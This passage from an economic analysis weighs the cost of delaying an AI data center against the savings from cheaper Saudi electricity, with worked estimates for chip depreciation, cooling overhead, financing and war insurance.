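But this comparison exaggerates the value of speed. Revenue isn't profit, and an owner may recover some of the lost revenue later. A delay also happens only once, while the owner saves on electricity every year. Together AI's figure is a forecast for a center that doesn't exist yet.

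A fairer estimate includes costs. Suppose the center's chips cost $3 billion and last five years, and the rest of the center costs $1 billion and lasts fifteen. Recovering both sums with a 10 percent return takes about $920 million a year. Running costs add $100 million, and electricity at the Saudi cloud rate adds $42 million. That leaves an annual profit of about $935 million on $2 billion of revenue. The 10 percent return, the 15-year life and the running costs follow Alshehri and colleagues' assumptions, and the chip cost is illustrative.

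The cost of a delay then depends mostly on whether the owner has already bought the chips. Five years of cheaper electricity is worth about $106 million today, and the last column of this table shows the yearly revenue at which the delay would cost the same amount.

| What the owner loses in a six-month delay | Cost of the delay | Revenue per megawatt at which price matters as much |
|---|---|---|
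| Half a year's use of chips it already has | $930 million | $3.5 million |
| Half a year's profit, with chips not yet bought | $470 million | $12.8 million |
| No profit, but all of it arrives six months later | $165 million | $16.7 million |

Idle chips are the most expensive case because they lose value even when unused. The owner saves on electricity and other running costs during the delay but loses half a year of the chips' short working life. The low threshold in this case applies only to owners who have already spent the money. Below about $10.7 million per megawatt, the center wouldn't cover its full costs, so building it wouldn't make sense.

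An owner who knows about the delay early enough can order the chips later and perhaps get a newer generation. If customers wait and prices hold, the owner loses only the return on six months of waiting. Even then, the six months are worth more than the cheaper electricity, but that would reverse if revenue fell by about one-sixth, from $20 million to $16.7 million per megawatt. Such a drop is quite possible. Alshehri and colleagues warn that the rush to build could leave some regions with too many data centers and push prices down.

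Bruch's argument about the pace of AI makes the mildest case less likely. A customer that needs computing for its next model will probably rent it elsewhere rather than wait six months. Alshehri and colleagues also find that a data center earns most of its economic value in its early years, before its chips become outdated. A six-month delay therefore probably costs most developers closer to $470 million than to $165 million, and even more if the chips are already in a warehouse.

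These sums also explain why expensive on-site power in the United States doesn't drive developers to the Gulf. A developer that uses turbines for only five years pays about $34 per megawatt-hour more than the average grid price. For 100 MW, that is $30 million a year, or $150 million over the five years. The turbines are a good investment if they let the center start six months earlier and avoid losing $470 million of profit. This is consistent with S&P Global's report that customers were paying a premium for faster turbine delivery.

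### Desert heat, interest and insurance

Even a large change in the electricity price has a modest effect on the cost of computing. Alshehri and colleagues estimate that doubling the Saudi price to $96 would raise the cost of computing by at least 10 percent. They assume a data center costs $10 million per megawatt, a quarter of the figure used here. In the example with $4 billion of chips and buildings, doubling the price adds only about 4 percent. Utilization matters far more. In Alshehri and colleagues' model, a unit of computing costs nearly seven times as much when the data center runs at 10 percent of capacity as when it runs at close to 80 percent.

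Heat offsets part of the price advantage. Existing Saudi data centers draw an average of 1.5 MW for every megawatt their computers use, compared with about 1.1 MW for AI centers in cool climates, according to the same study. At the lower ratio, the computers in an American center that draws 100 MW use 91 MW. Running them in Saudi Arabia at the higher ratio would take 136 MW, which would reduce the yearly saving, compared with paying the average American price, from $28 million to about $13 million. If the American center paid less than $65 per megawatt-hour, as many in Texas do, its electricity bill would be lower than the Saudi center's. But Texas is also hot, and a new Saudi center with liquid cooling should have a ratio below 1.5.

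Cooling matters more if the grid connection limits the size of the site. A 100 MW connection would supply 67 MW of computers at the Saudi average, compared with 91 MW in a cool climate. If each megawatt of computers earns $20 million a year, the site in the cool climate would earn almost $500 million a year more. A developer in Riyadh therefore has more to gain from better cooling, or from a larger connection, than from a lower tariff.

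Financing can also matter more than cheaper electricity. An extra percentage point of interest on $4 billion costs $40 million in the first year, more than the $28 million saved on electricity. Discussing offshore wind in the spring podcast, Bruch said that some large projects depended more on interest rates than on technology. Financing could favor Saudi Arabia, since a state lender may offer Humain cheaper loans than a private bank would, but a foreign developer without state support might pay more to borrow there than in Texas.

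War insurance at 1 percent of the center's value, the illustrative rate used earlier, would cost another $40 million a year. Together, the insurance and the extra interest would cost $80 million a year, almost three times the electricity saving. If a Saudi site gained $470 million of profit by opening six months earlier, that profit would still cover both costs for nearly six years.
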